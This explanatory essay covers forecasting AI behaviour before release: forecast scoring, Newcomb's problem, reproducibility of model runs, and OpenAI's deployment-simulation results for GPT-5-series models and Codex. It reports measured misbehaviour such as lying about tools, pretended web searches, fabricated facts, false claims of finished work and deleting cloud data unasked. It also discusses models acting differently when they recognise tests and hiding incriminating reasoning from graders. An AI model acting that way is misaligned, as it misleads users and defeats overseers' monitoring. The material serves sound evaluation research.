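# How accurately deployed AI systems can be predicted, and how being predicted affects their choices

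## What it means to predict an AI system, and Newcomb's problem

Predicting an AI system means forecasting what it will do, usually before its developer releases it. Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent, a program that can read files, send messages and carry out tasks with little supervision, to answer customers' questions about their accounts. The company wants to know whether the agent will leak a customer's data. Testing it on live accounts would be a poor way to find out, because the leak could happen during the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about unreleased models at OpenAI. So the company has to forecast the agent's behavior. The agent may well know that the company does this, because language models train on public documents, including ones that describe how developers test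 their models.

Predicting whether the agent will leak can mean estimating how many leaks to expect over a million conversations, or judging whether it will leak in one particular conversation. The expected number is mostly enough for the company to decide whether to release the agent, but a filter that has to stop a bad message before it goes out needs a prediction about that message. How well anyone can predict the agent is a separate question from how the agent acts when it knows someone has predicted it, since a system can be easy to predict without knowing that anyone is predicting it.

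A *predictor* is any person, program or procedure that forecasts an agent's behaviour, including an engineer with a hunch or an AI model that reads the agent's logs. The *target* is the AI system whose behaviour the predictor forecasts. *Deployment* is the use of the system on real tasks, as opposed to tests. A *rate forecast* is a forecast of how often a behaviour will occur over many uses, and a *single-case prediction* is a forecast of what the target will do on one occasion. A *policy* is a rule that specifies, for each situation, what an agent does or the probability of each action it might take.

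### How a language model produces an answer

The word "policy" describes a language model almost literally, whereas for people it is a theorist's abstraction. The model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary deployment they stay the same until the developer ships a new version. The model's input is a prompt, which includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the contents of any file it has opened. The procedure uses the weights and the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A random draw picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens, and at temperature zero the program always takes the likeliest.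 *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests treating a language model as a program whose architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling settings determine its output.

Random sampling limits the accuracy of single-case predictions but not of rate forecasts. Suppose that for some prompt the weights give a 30% chance of an answer that leaks data. Someone who knew this exactly could make a perfect rate forecast, but their best single-case prediction would be "no leak", which would be wrong 30% of the time. Studying the weights further would not improve that prediction, because the remaining error comes from the random sampling.

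A rate over a whole deployment also depends on which prompts customers send. It is the policy averaged over those prompts, so a forecaster can get it wrong by misjudging either how the model responds or which prompts it will get. Misjudging the prompts is a larger source of error for agents, because each file an agent opens and each reply it gets from another program becomes part of its next prompt.

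### How to score a forecast

The simplest score for single-case predictions is the share of correct guesses. For rare behaviour, this score is nearly worthless on its own. If the agent leaks in one conversation in a thousand, a predictor that always answers "no leak" is right 99.9% of the time and never catches a leak. Computing the share separately for conversations with and without a leak fixes this. The share of correct guesses also suits the crudest rate forecasts, which predict only whether a behaviour will become more or less common when a new model replaces an old one.

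A finer test of a rate forecast is whether it identifies the risky situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), a study of whether models can forecast their own conduct, measured how often each model did something in each of many conditions. In its sycophancy test, for instance, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user pushes back. The predictor gives a rate for every condition, and its score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates. The score is 1 when the two rise and fall together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when predicted rates tend to fall as measured rates rise. A predictor that gives the same rate for every condition scores 0 under the paper's rules, even if that rate is right on average, because it doesn't distinguish between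 conditions.

Correlation ignores the level of the forecast, though. Predictions of 1%, 2% and 3% correlate perfectly with true rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. For this reason Blandfort and Pawar report two more numbers. Write ŷ for the predicted rate in a condition, y for the measured one, and C for the number of conditions:

- mean absolute error = (1/C) Σ |ŷ − y|
- signed bias = (1/C) Σ (ŷ − y)

In the example, the mean absolute error is 18 percentage points and the bias is −18, so the predictions are consistently too low. They also estimate a noise ceiling, which is the correlation a perfect predictor could reach given how few times the behaviour was measured. If a behaviour has a true rate of 10%, twenty trials will show no instance of it about one time in eight, and failing to match that zero should not be counted as a prediction error.

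For rare harms, differences in percentage points are a misleading measure of forecast error. Williams and colleagues forecast that a new OpenAI model would show a fault they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The real figure was 35.2. The gap is only about three hundredths of a percentage point, but a company that serves a million responses a day would have planned for 17 incidents daily and got 352. Williams and colleagues therefore divide the larger rate by the smaller, which here gives about 21. A forecast that is twice the real rate and one that is half of it both score 2. To avoid dividing by zero, they add half an event to every count before computing a rate, so no occurrences in 100,000 simulated responses becomes a forecast of roughly 0.5 per 100,000.

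They also use correlation, but on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold difference counts the same among rare behaviours as among common ones. They acknowledge that the factor is awkward for statistical tests, so for those they use a likelihood score, which penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed count.

The company with the leaking agent would probably want to know the factor first, because it converts directly into a number of incidents. Correlation across situations is more useful for deciding where to put the safeguards.

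### Newcomb's problem

All of these scores treat the target like the weather, which is unaffected by the forecast. An agent that knows about the forecast may change its behaviour in response. Developers already see a mild form of this in evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. They worry that such a model may act differently in tests than in deployment. Newcomb's problem is a much older and simpler case from philosophy, in which an agent knows that someone has predicted its choice.

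A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The player knows all of this except the forecast.

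| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the puzzle in 1960, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002) reports that the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969. One-boxers point out that people who take only the opaque box almost always leave with $1 million. Two-boxers reply that the opaque box's contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it holds.

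Each side tends to find its own answer obvious. The columnist Martin Gardner put the problem to *Scientific American* readers in 1973, and his *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's report on their replies in 1974. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both.

Those letters also show why a predictor's "accuracy" needs a careful definition. Opinion was split about five to two, so according to Slate, an ordinary predictor could be right more than 70% of the time by guessing "one box" for everybody. It would be right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, with no insight into any individual player. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, rules this out by requiring the same probability of a correct forecast, R, for players who take one box and for players who take two. The problem of rare leaks needs the same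 fix. Neal also states conditions that most discussions leave implicit: the player has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, cares only about the money from this one round, and knows nothing that should change the player's estimate of the predictor's accuracy.

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers several general rules that bear on the case:

- Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects, and on the standard reading it takes both boxes.
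- Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose performance would be the best news, and it takes one.
- Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed as a rival to both, tells an agent to choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure. It also takes one box.

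### Posing the problem to software

For most of its history, Newcomb's problem has looked fanciful. Thirteen of the letters that Nozick read called its conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four more said the predictor could not exist. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls it science fiction. According to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, a predictor would need to measure and simulate a person's brain in far more detail than is now possible to forecast their considered choice with near certainty. That may be impossible even in principle if quantum effects matter to how the brain works, because nobody can copy a quantum state without disturbing the original.

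Defenders of Newcomb's problem have given two replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry holds that a theory of choice should cover all possible decision problems, realistic or not, and adds that many realistic problems resemble Newcomb's. Neal argues that people could face Newcomb's problem today with a moderately good predictor, because ordinary statistical patterns in people's traits and choices would make it accurate enough for the decision theories to disagree. But Neal agrees that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts.

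An operator who holds a model's weights can stage Newcomb's problem by describing the boxes in a prompt, recording the model's answer, setting the prize accordingly, and then running the same prompt again for real. Kovarik and colleagues give this as a reason to study such puzzles with AI agents, since it fully explains how the predictor works. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), problems like Newcomb's seem to arise when some other part of an agent's surroundings behaves as the agent does, whether that is a very similar agent or a good enough simulation. A copy of the model on the developer's test server clearly qualifies. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009), which predates current language models, described a company deciding which decision theory to build into AI programs that might face such problems.

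One complication with the literal version is random sampling. If a model takes one box with probability 0.9, two independent runs will give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so using the first run to predict the second is 82% accurate overall. But when the second run takes both boxes, the first run will have done the same only 10% of the time, so the setup fails Neal's requirement of equal accuracy for both choices. Nozick avoided the human version of this problem by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to decide by a random event. An operator can remove most of the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero.

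The other complication is that Newcomb's problem assumes a player who consistently wants money. Whether a given language model pursues any goal that consistently is an empirical question, and Kovarik and colleagues claim only that certain things are true of an AI agent if it behaves rationally.

Suppose the company's agent does have aims, and that access to customer accounts serves them. The company grants access only if it forecasts no leak, so access corresponds to the million in Newcomb's problem, and whatever the agent could gain by leaking corresponds to the thousand. The match is not exact, because Newcomb's player cannot see into the opaque box, whereas an agent working on real accounts can infer that the company forecast no leak, unless it suspects that the accounts are part of a test.

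## Why an AI system may be easier to predict than a person

The company with the customer-service agent can test its agent in ways that no employer can test an employee. It can make an exact copy, show the copy a tempting customer file, watch whether it leaks the contents, erase every trace of the test and try again with another file. It doesn't need to understand how the agent works to do this. Most of the case for thinking AI systems are more predictable than people rests on operations like these. But only someone who holds the weights has full access to them, and people without that access are rather bad at predicting AI systems.

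### What a predictor can do with software

A model's weights are a file that a computer can copy exactly, so anyone who runs the copy can observe the target's own policy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that reliably predicting a person would also require a copy. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he writes that he can find no operational difference between a perfect predictor of someone and a second instance of that person. He had explained why in a 2006 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Someone facing Newcomb's problem could base the choice on anything, such as the number of letters in a few childhood memories, so a predictor that reliably foresees this choice must be able to foresee everything else about them. A reader objected that perhaps only a small part of the brain matters to the choice. That is probably true of most people, but a predictor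 that models only that part will fail on anyone who decides in an unusual way.

Nobody can copy a person today. Whether anyone ever could is an open scientific question, according to Aaronson's 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. He describes two possibilities. If only the firing of neurons matters, and the quantum events underneath are noise, a good enough scanner could record a brain's state as ordinary information. If molecular detail matters, the no-cloning theorem, which rules out copying quantum states, applies to the brain too, and a predictor might not even have reliable probabilities for what the person will do. A language model's random sampling is a much smaller obstacle to prediction, because anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities.

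Copies of an AI system are more useful for prediction because testing them needn't change them. A language model with fixed weights keeps nothing from a conversation once the operator deletes the text, so every run can start from the same state. A person remembers earlier tests and may be bored or suspicious by the next one. Aaronson calls AI, as people now use it, "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible". The operator can also return to a point partway through a run, such as when the agent has opened a customer's file but hasn't yet written its reply, and continue from there a thousand times.

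Those thousand continuations measure the probability of an act in one situation, which nobody can do with a person. An employee alone with a customer's file either leaks it or doesn't, and that single outcome is all anyone can observe. To estimate the probability, the employer has to rely on how this employee behaved on other occasions, or on how other employees behaved in similar situations.

Repetition also lets the company change one detail and keep everything else the same. It can run the same conversation with and without a line in which the customer claims to be in a hurry, and any difference in the leak rate beyond chance comes from that line. A psychologist studying the same effect in people has to compare two groups that may not be alike, and learns mostly about averages. A forecaster can use such comparisons to learn which features of the real deployment a test has to get right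 and which it can ignore.

Someone who holds the weights can also record every intermediate number the model computes (its activations) without disturbing the computation. Brain scanners capture far less of what a brain is doing. Aaronson discusses an experiment by Soon and colleagues, who used scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, four or more seconds ahead, and were right about 60% of the time. A crude program that Aaronson once wrote, which guessed a user's next key press only from earlier ones, was regularly right about 70% of the time. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that the scans added little. Someone with complete access to a model's internals may still not understand them, however. *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 legal paper by Rane, points out that even the creators of an AI system often can't say why it did what it did. For now, someone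 with the weights can predict the model much more dependably by running a copy than by trying to interpret its internals.

An operator can log every prompt an AI system receives and every answer it gives, while no one has a comparable record of any person's life. A forecaster can replay realistic situations from these logs to a new model and predict how it will behave, then later check the forecast against the new model's logs.

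### What an exact re-run requires

Copying the weights doesn't guarantee the same answer to the same question. To reproduce one particular act, an operator has to match all of the following:

- the weights, at the same numerical precision
- the whole prompt, including the developer's instructions, which the user may never see
- any memory, such as notes from earlier sessions that the system adds to the prompt
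- the random numbers that the sampling procedure draws
- the numerical conditions on the server, meaning its hardware, its software version and how many requests it processes together
- the results of every tool the agent uses, such as web pages, file contents and replies from other people

On most commercial services, the same prompt can produce different text even at temperature zero, where no random numbers are used. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

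A model's answer depends on an enormous number of such sums. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest order for adding the numbers depends on the size of the batch. One user's result therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service. The variation comes from changes in the batch, since He found that the same batch gives the same result every time. Many engineers had instead blamed the chip's parallel processors for finishing in an unpredictable order. The differences are tiny and mostly harmless, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the text then continues from a different word.

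Thinking Machines measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the standard routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix made the system slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the better version of the fix and 26 seconds without it.

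Even then, a different chip or software version can produce different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that the output can also vary with the number and type of chips, and that the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain and the final answer.

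How much this matters depends on what the predictor is trying to predict. One Feynman run would have matched another's exact text less than 8% of the time, but it would have been close to perfect as a forecast of where the model would say Feynman was born, since Queens is part of New York City. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, recommend predicting coarse outcomes for a similar reason. Nobody can forecast every turn of the wheel in a self-driving car's journey, but the passenger only wants to know whether the car will arrive safely. Likewise, the company needs to know whether the agent leaks, not how it words its apology. Rounding can make that forecast unreliable only when the agent's decision is nearly a toss-up or its reasoning is long enough for small differences to grow.

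For agents, tool results are probably the hardest condition to reproduce. The operator can record the web pages and files that the original agent saw and feed them to the copy, but this works only while the copy requests the same ones. Still, the list of conditions for an AI system is finite and mostly under the operator's control. For a person, the list would include the state of their brain and everything their senses take in, and no experimenter can hold either constant.

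### The ceiling that random sampling sets

Suppose the operator has matched everything except the random numbers, and the model does A in this situation with probability 0.9. Always guessing A is right 90% of the time and doesn't require running anything. If everything other than A counts as one alternative, running a copy once and predicting whatever it does is right only 82% of the time, as with the two runs in Newcomb's problem.

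The copy does worse because its own random draws add noise to the forecast. Let q be the probability that a predictor guesses "A" on a given occasion. Without the random numbers, its guess can't depend on how the target's draw will come out, so its accuracy is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

Suppose a model does A 90% of the time, and a predictor guesses A with probability q without seeing the random numbers that settle each choice. The predictor is right with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which is largest when q is 1. It therefore can't beat 90%, however much it knows about the model. If it copies a single run, q is 0.9 and its accuracy is 82%. Taking the majority of three runs raises the accuracy to about 88%, and the majority of five to about 89%. Once the runs have shown that A is more likely, the predictor should always guess A.

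Forecasts of how often the system will do A have no such limit. If a predictor runs the copy 100 times and counts how often it does A, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.87 and 0.93. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.003.

Giving the copy the same random numbers as the target would remove the limit on its accuracy. Software usually generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed, so an operator who fixes the seed in advance can give it to the copy. If the other conditions also match, the copy then does exactly what the target will do.

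Zhou and colleagues use the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no predictor can remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge or methods. A forecaster can separate these two sources of error for a model by running it repeatedly, which shows how random its behavior is. But a forecaster who is wrong about a person 30% of the time can't tell whether the person is fickle or the forecast is poor.

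### How well people predict each other, and AI systems

That problem affects the best measurements of human predictability. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, further trained an open language model from Meta on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They tested it on participants who weren't in its training data, giving it each participant's earlier choices and having it predict the next one. The score for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. The specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments averaged 0.56, or about 57%.

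For comparison, a predictor that knew the 0.9 in the example above exactly would average about 0.33 on that model, or a typical probability of 72%. The comparison is loose because the experiments offered different numbers of options, but it shows that a middling score can come from randomness in the target's choices as well as from the predictor's ignorance. Nobody can rerun the participants to find out which. The experiments also tested small choices in laboratory tasks, so their scores may not show how well anyone could predict whether a particular employee will betray a customer.

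When the predictor is a person with no special tools, a human is easier to predict than an AI system. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) had 119 students play a video game about landing a spaceship on the moon. The students then watched recordings of landings by an AI system and by a human operator, each cut off after 50% to 75% of the landing, and guessed whether the ship would land safely. They were right about 59% of the time for the AI and about 68% of the time for the human. The study used recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often, so the gap wasn't due to one being a better pilot.

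After watching most of the AI's landing, the students predicted the outcome correctly 59% of the time, slightly less than the 60% they would have scored by guessing "success" every time. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap between predicting the AI and predicting people to flying style. People usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and then came down, whereas the AI tended to drift outside the marked area and slide back in along the ground. Telling the students whether a person or the AI was flying made no difference. The students didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI, and those who had landed well themselves were more confident in their guesses but no more accurate.

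The AI in this study was a small neural network trained for one game, and a language model that learned from human writing may behave in more familiar ways. However, a result from Centaur suggests, as the moon landings did, that experience with people helps mostly in predicting people. In a set of economic games, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy, but those of an artificial player with similar statistics with only 35%. Human participants in the original study had shown the same pattern.

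According to Rane, people share a biology, many basic experiences and often a culture, and they use these to infer what someone else intends. The same habit misleads them about AI systems, which developers train to sound human but whose behaviour can differ from human behaviour in unexpected ways. Rane concludes that the law shouldn't expect ordinary people to foresee harmful AI behaviour.

An AI system can be harder to predict than a person for one observer and far easier for another who can copy it. The students in the moon-landing study had to rely on what they saw and their intuition. Someone with the AI's weights and the game state saved at the cut-off could have run the program to the end of the landing and learned the answer, apart from any randomness in its choices. Nobody could have done this with the human operator.

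### Whether intelligence defeats prediction

One might expect even the well-equipped observer to fall behind as AI systems become more capable. In an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there is a trade-off between intelligence and predictability. If a duller system can easily predict what a target will do, they suggest, the target can't be so intelligent after all. Their main argument goes like this:

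1. No intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated.
2. A procedure for predicting whether an AI system is safe would have to be simpler than the system. A sufficiently intelligent system could therefore run the procedure on itself, and would know the result of its deliberation in advance.
3. So no such procedure can exist.

The argument's weak point is its claim that a predictor must be simpler than its target. A copy of an AI system is exactly as complex as the original, and it finds the answer by going through the same deliberation earlier, on another machine. This works even if the first premise is true. Whoever runs the copy doesn't need to follow its reasoning, just as someone can find out what move a chess program will make without understanding chess.

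Aaronson answers a related objection, that predicting an agent might take as much computing power as the agent uses. He replies that it takes only slightly more, because complexity theorists know of a program that can simulate any program that takes n² steps, where n is the size of the input, in about n^2.0001 steps. The predictor also has to keep the prediction from the agent, who could otherwise defy it, but can seal it in an envelope for the agent to read afterwards.

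Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a predictor as complex as its target could be just as dangerous and would itself need checking. This is a good reason to be careful about where the copy runs. If the copy works on invented accounts and has no connection to the outside world, its leaks do no harm, and the company doesn't have to predict it first. But the company must be sure that the isolation holds, which is harder with a more capable system. Intelligence doesn't prevent a re-run, but it can make the target's situation much harder to duplicate, because a capable copy may recognise that the accounts are invented and behave differently from the agent on real ones.

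They also concede that their argument only rules out certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence, and an AI system's behaviour could be predictable in the same way. The argument therefore matters little when a company is deciding whether to release a system that might leak data, because the company could only ever expect a forecast of how often leaks would happen. It matters more for a catastrophe that must not happen even once. A thousand test runs without a failure show only that the true failure rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000, and only for the situations tested.

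### What developers, evaluators and users can each do

A developer that runs its own model can use every method described so far, because it holds the weights, controls the server, can save the random seeds and has the logs. But it does not yet have next month's prompts or the tool results that will come with them.

An outside evaluator's access depends on the developer. Many evaluators use an API, which lets their programs send prompts to the model. They can repeat a prompt thousands of times, change one detail and estimate how often the model responds in a given way. They usually can't see the activations or the logs of real conversations, and they can't control how busy the server is. If the developer has published the weights, an evaluator with enough hardware can do nearly everything the developer can. But the evaluator still won't know what customers ask or what private instructions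 another company has added to the prompt, so forecasts of how often the model will respond in a given way to real users can still be far off.

An ordinary user can learn something about how much an AI's answers vary by asking the same question five times. Aaronson remarks that clicking the refresh button makes an AI produce a completely different work on the same subject. But five answers will almost certainly not reveal a leak that happens once in 10,000 conversations. The user also usually can't see the developer's instructions or hold the numerical conditions fixed. To predict rare and serious behaviour, the user therefore has to rely on the same kind of intuition that failed the students watching the moon landings.

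According to Rane, developers could foresee much of this harm if they spent the time and money, but they have little incentive to. In a recent lawsuit over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot, Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in, but the jury was unconvinced. Rane wants regulators to require tests and simulations before an AI system reaches consumers, and to make developers publish the results, so that courts can judge what each party could have foreseen.

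## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a customer-service agent has a record of what its customers ask. Before it releases a new version, it can cut each old conversation off after a customer's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count the replies that leak data. This method, called *deployment simulation*, uses last month's prompts as a substitute for next month's. OpenAI now does this before it releases models, and Williams and colleagues tested how accurate the forecasts were.

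### How the simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. From recent conversations with the current model, pick users' messages uniformly at random. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the *prefix*) and throw away what came after.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
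4. For each kind of misbehaviour, fix the instructions that an AI grader will use to recognise it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Uniform sampling allows the result to be used as a forecast of the failure rate on ordinary traffic. Many older tests use prompts that someone wrote or selected because they were likely to cause trouble, and a model that fails on 10% of those could have almost any failure rate on ordinary traffic. Using the same grader before and after release keeps the forecast and the outcome comparable, but both can still be wrong. If the grader misses half of all leaks both times, the forecast will look accurate even though it is too low.

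The simulation covers a single reply, so it doesn't capture how the new model's answers might change customers' follow-up messages. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

### How well it forecast the GPT-5 models

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four OpenAI models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, programs that call the models directly and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as harassment, and nine were misaligned conduct, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

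For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its forecasts and hypotheses, filing them publicly so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results. It predicted that simulation would beat two simpler methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The team filed its first forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes but too late to inform the release.

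Simulation did well at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. For the kinds of forbidden content that both methods cover, simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. Challenging Prompts got 7 of the 13 right (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where its prompts had drawn no bad answers from any of the models and so couldn't predict a change. When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

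OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and real rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Almost any sensible forecast will correlate well, though, because common misbehaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that nothing would change.

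The preregistered comparison came out much the same way. Simulation had the better likelihood score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the no-change assumption (p = 0.66, nowhere near support for the hypothesis). These six categories, with rates per 100,000 replies, show how that happened:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
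|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted an increase, which assuming no change would necessarily have missed. The simulation also predicted that the model would fabricate facts half as often as before, but the rate rose slightly. Overall, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues think the simulation has a fairly constant bias that hides small changes.

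A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't trust the simulation only for those. But it can replay the same prefixes with both the old and new models and compare the results. If the simulated rate is half the true rate for both models, the ratio between them is still right. In its GPT-5.6 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), OpenAI used this approach to forecast that the new model would make about 30% fewer false claims of completed work than GPT-5.5.

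Simulation beat Challenging Prompts at forecasting rates (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't treat this as confirmation because it had corrected errors in its analysis after seeing the outcomes. One of those errors, entering GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, had made the simulation look better by comparison because it made the no-change assumption look less accurate than it was.

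The method has had little further testing. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations to forecast the new model's behaviour, but it then changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. The GPT-5.4 study therefore remains the main blind test of the method.

### Why calculator hacking went wrong

The forecast for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches described earlier, was 21 times too low. It implied that the rate would fall sixfold, but the rate tripled. This is odd, because the same method would have caught the fault when it first appeared. When the team replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, the automated audit flagged it as a new kind of misbehaviour.

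A forecast can fail because the replay doesn't reproduce the real service, or because users send the new model different messages. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own deployment. This replay has the right messages, so any gap between its rate and the real one must come from the simulated environment, apart from chance. The gap between this replay and the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, comes from the change in messages. The two multiply to give the whole error:

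real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate on own prefixes) × (rate on own prefixes ÷ forecast)

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The main suspected cause is that the simulated replies came from different sampling software than ChatGPT's, a mismatch OpenAI says it has since fixed. A developer can repair its own software more easily than it can foresee what users will type. But when OpenAI ran the same check on GPT-5.5 after the fix, the environment alone still produced a median error of 1.5-fold, and several errors were too large to be chance. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel each other, so fixing one may make some forecasts worse.

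Changes in what users write make forecasting harder even while the model stays the same. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users may not be responsible for all of the variation. The variation still suggests that forecasters should use the most recent conversations available, rather than the longer window that Williams and colleagues used.

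### Simulating an agent's tools

When an agent uses tools, the recording has no result to return once the new model does something different, such as opening another file. Running the test on live systems is too risky.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model play the part of the computer. When the agent under test issues a command, the simulator writes a plausible result. The team tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

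- the record of the original run, so that identical commands get identical results, including any network failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed container where the simulator can actually run commands
- a searchable collection of real commands and results from other runs
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. But the simulator and the judge were both versions of GPT-5.4, and a judge may miss faults it would make itself. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, OpenAI reported 42%.

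One of these forecasts roughly came true, which is better evidence. Simulated coding tasks indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, the company's monitoring showed increases of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a better result for the next model. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders have relied on to detect this kind of misbehaviour. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to worse detection. Astra also did better in OpenAI's separate alignment tests, so the improvement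 is probably real, but its size is hard to judge.

### Whether the model can tell that it is in a simulation

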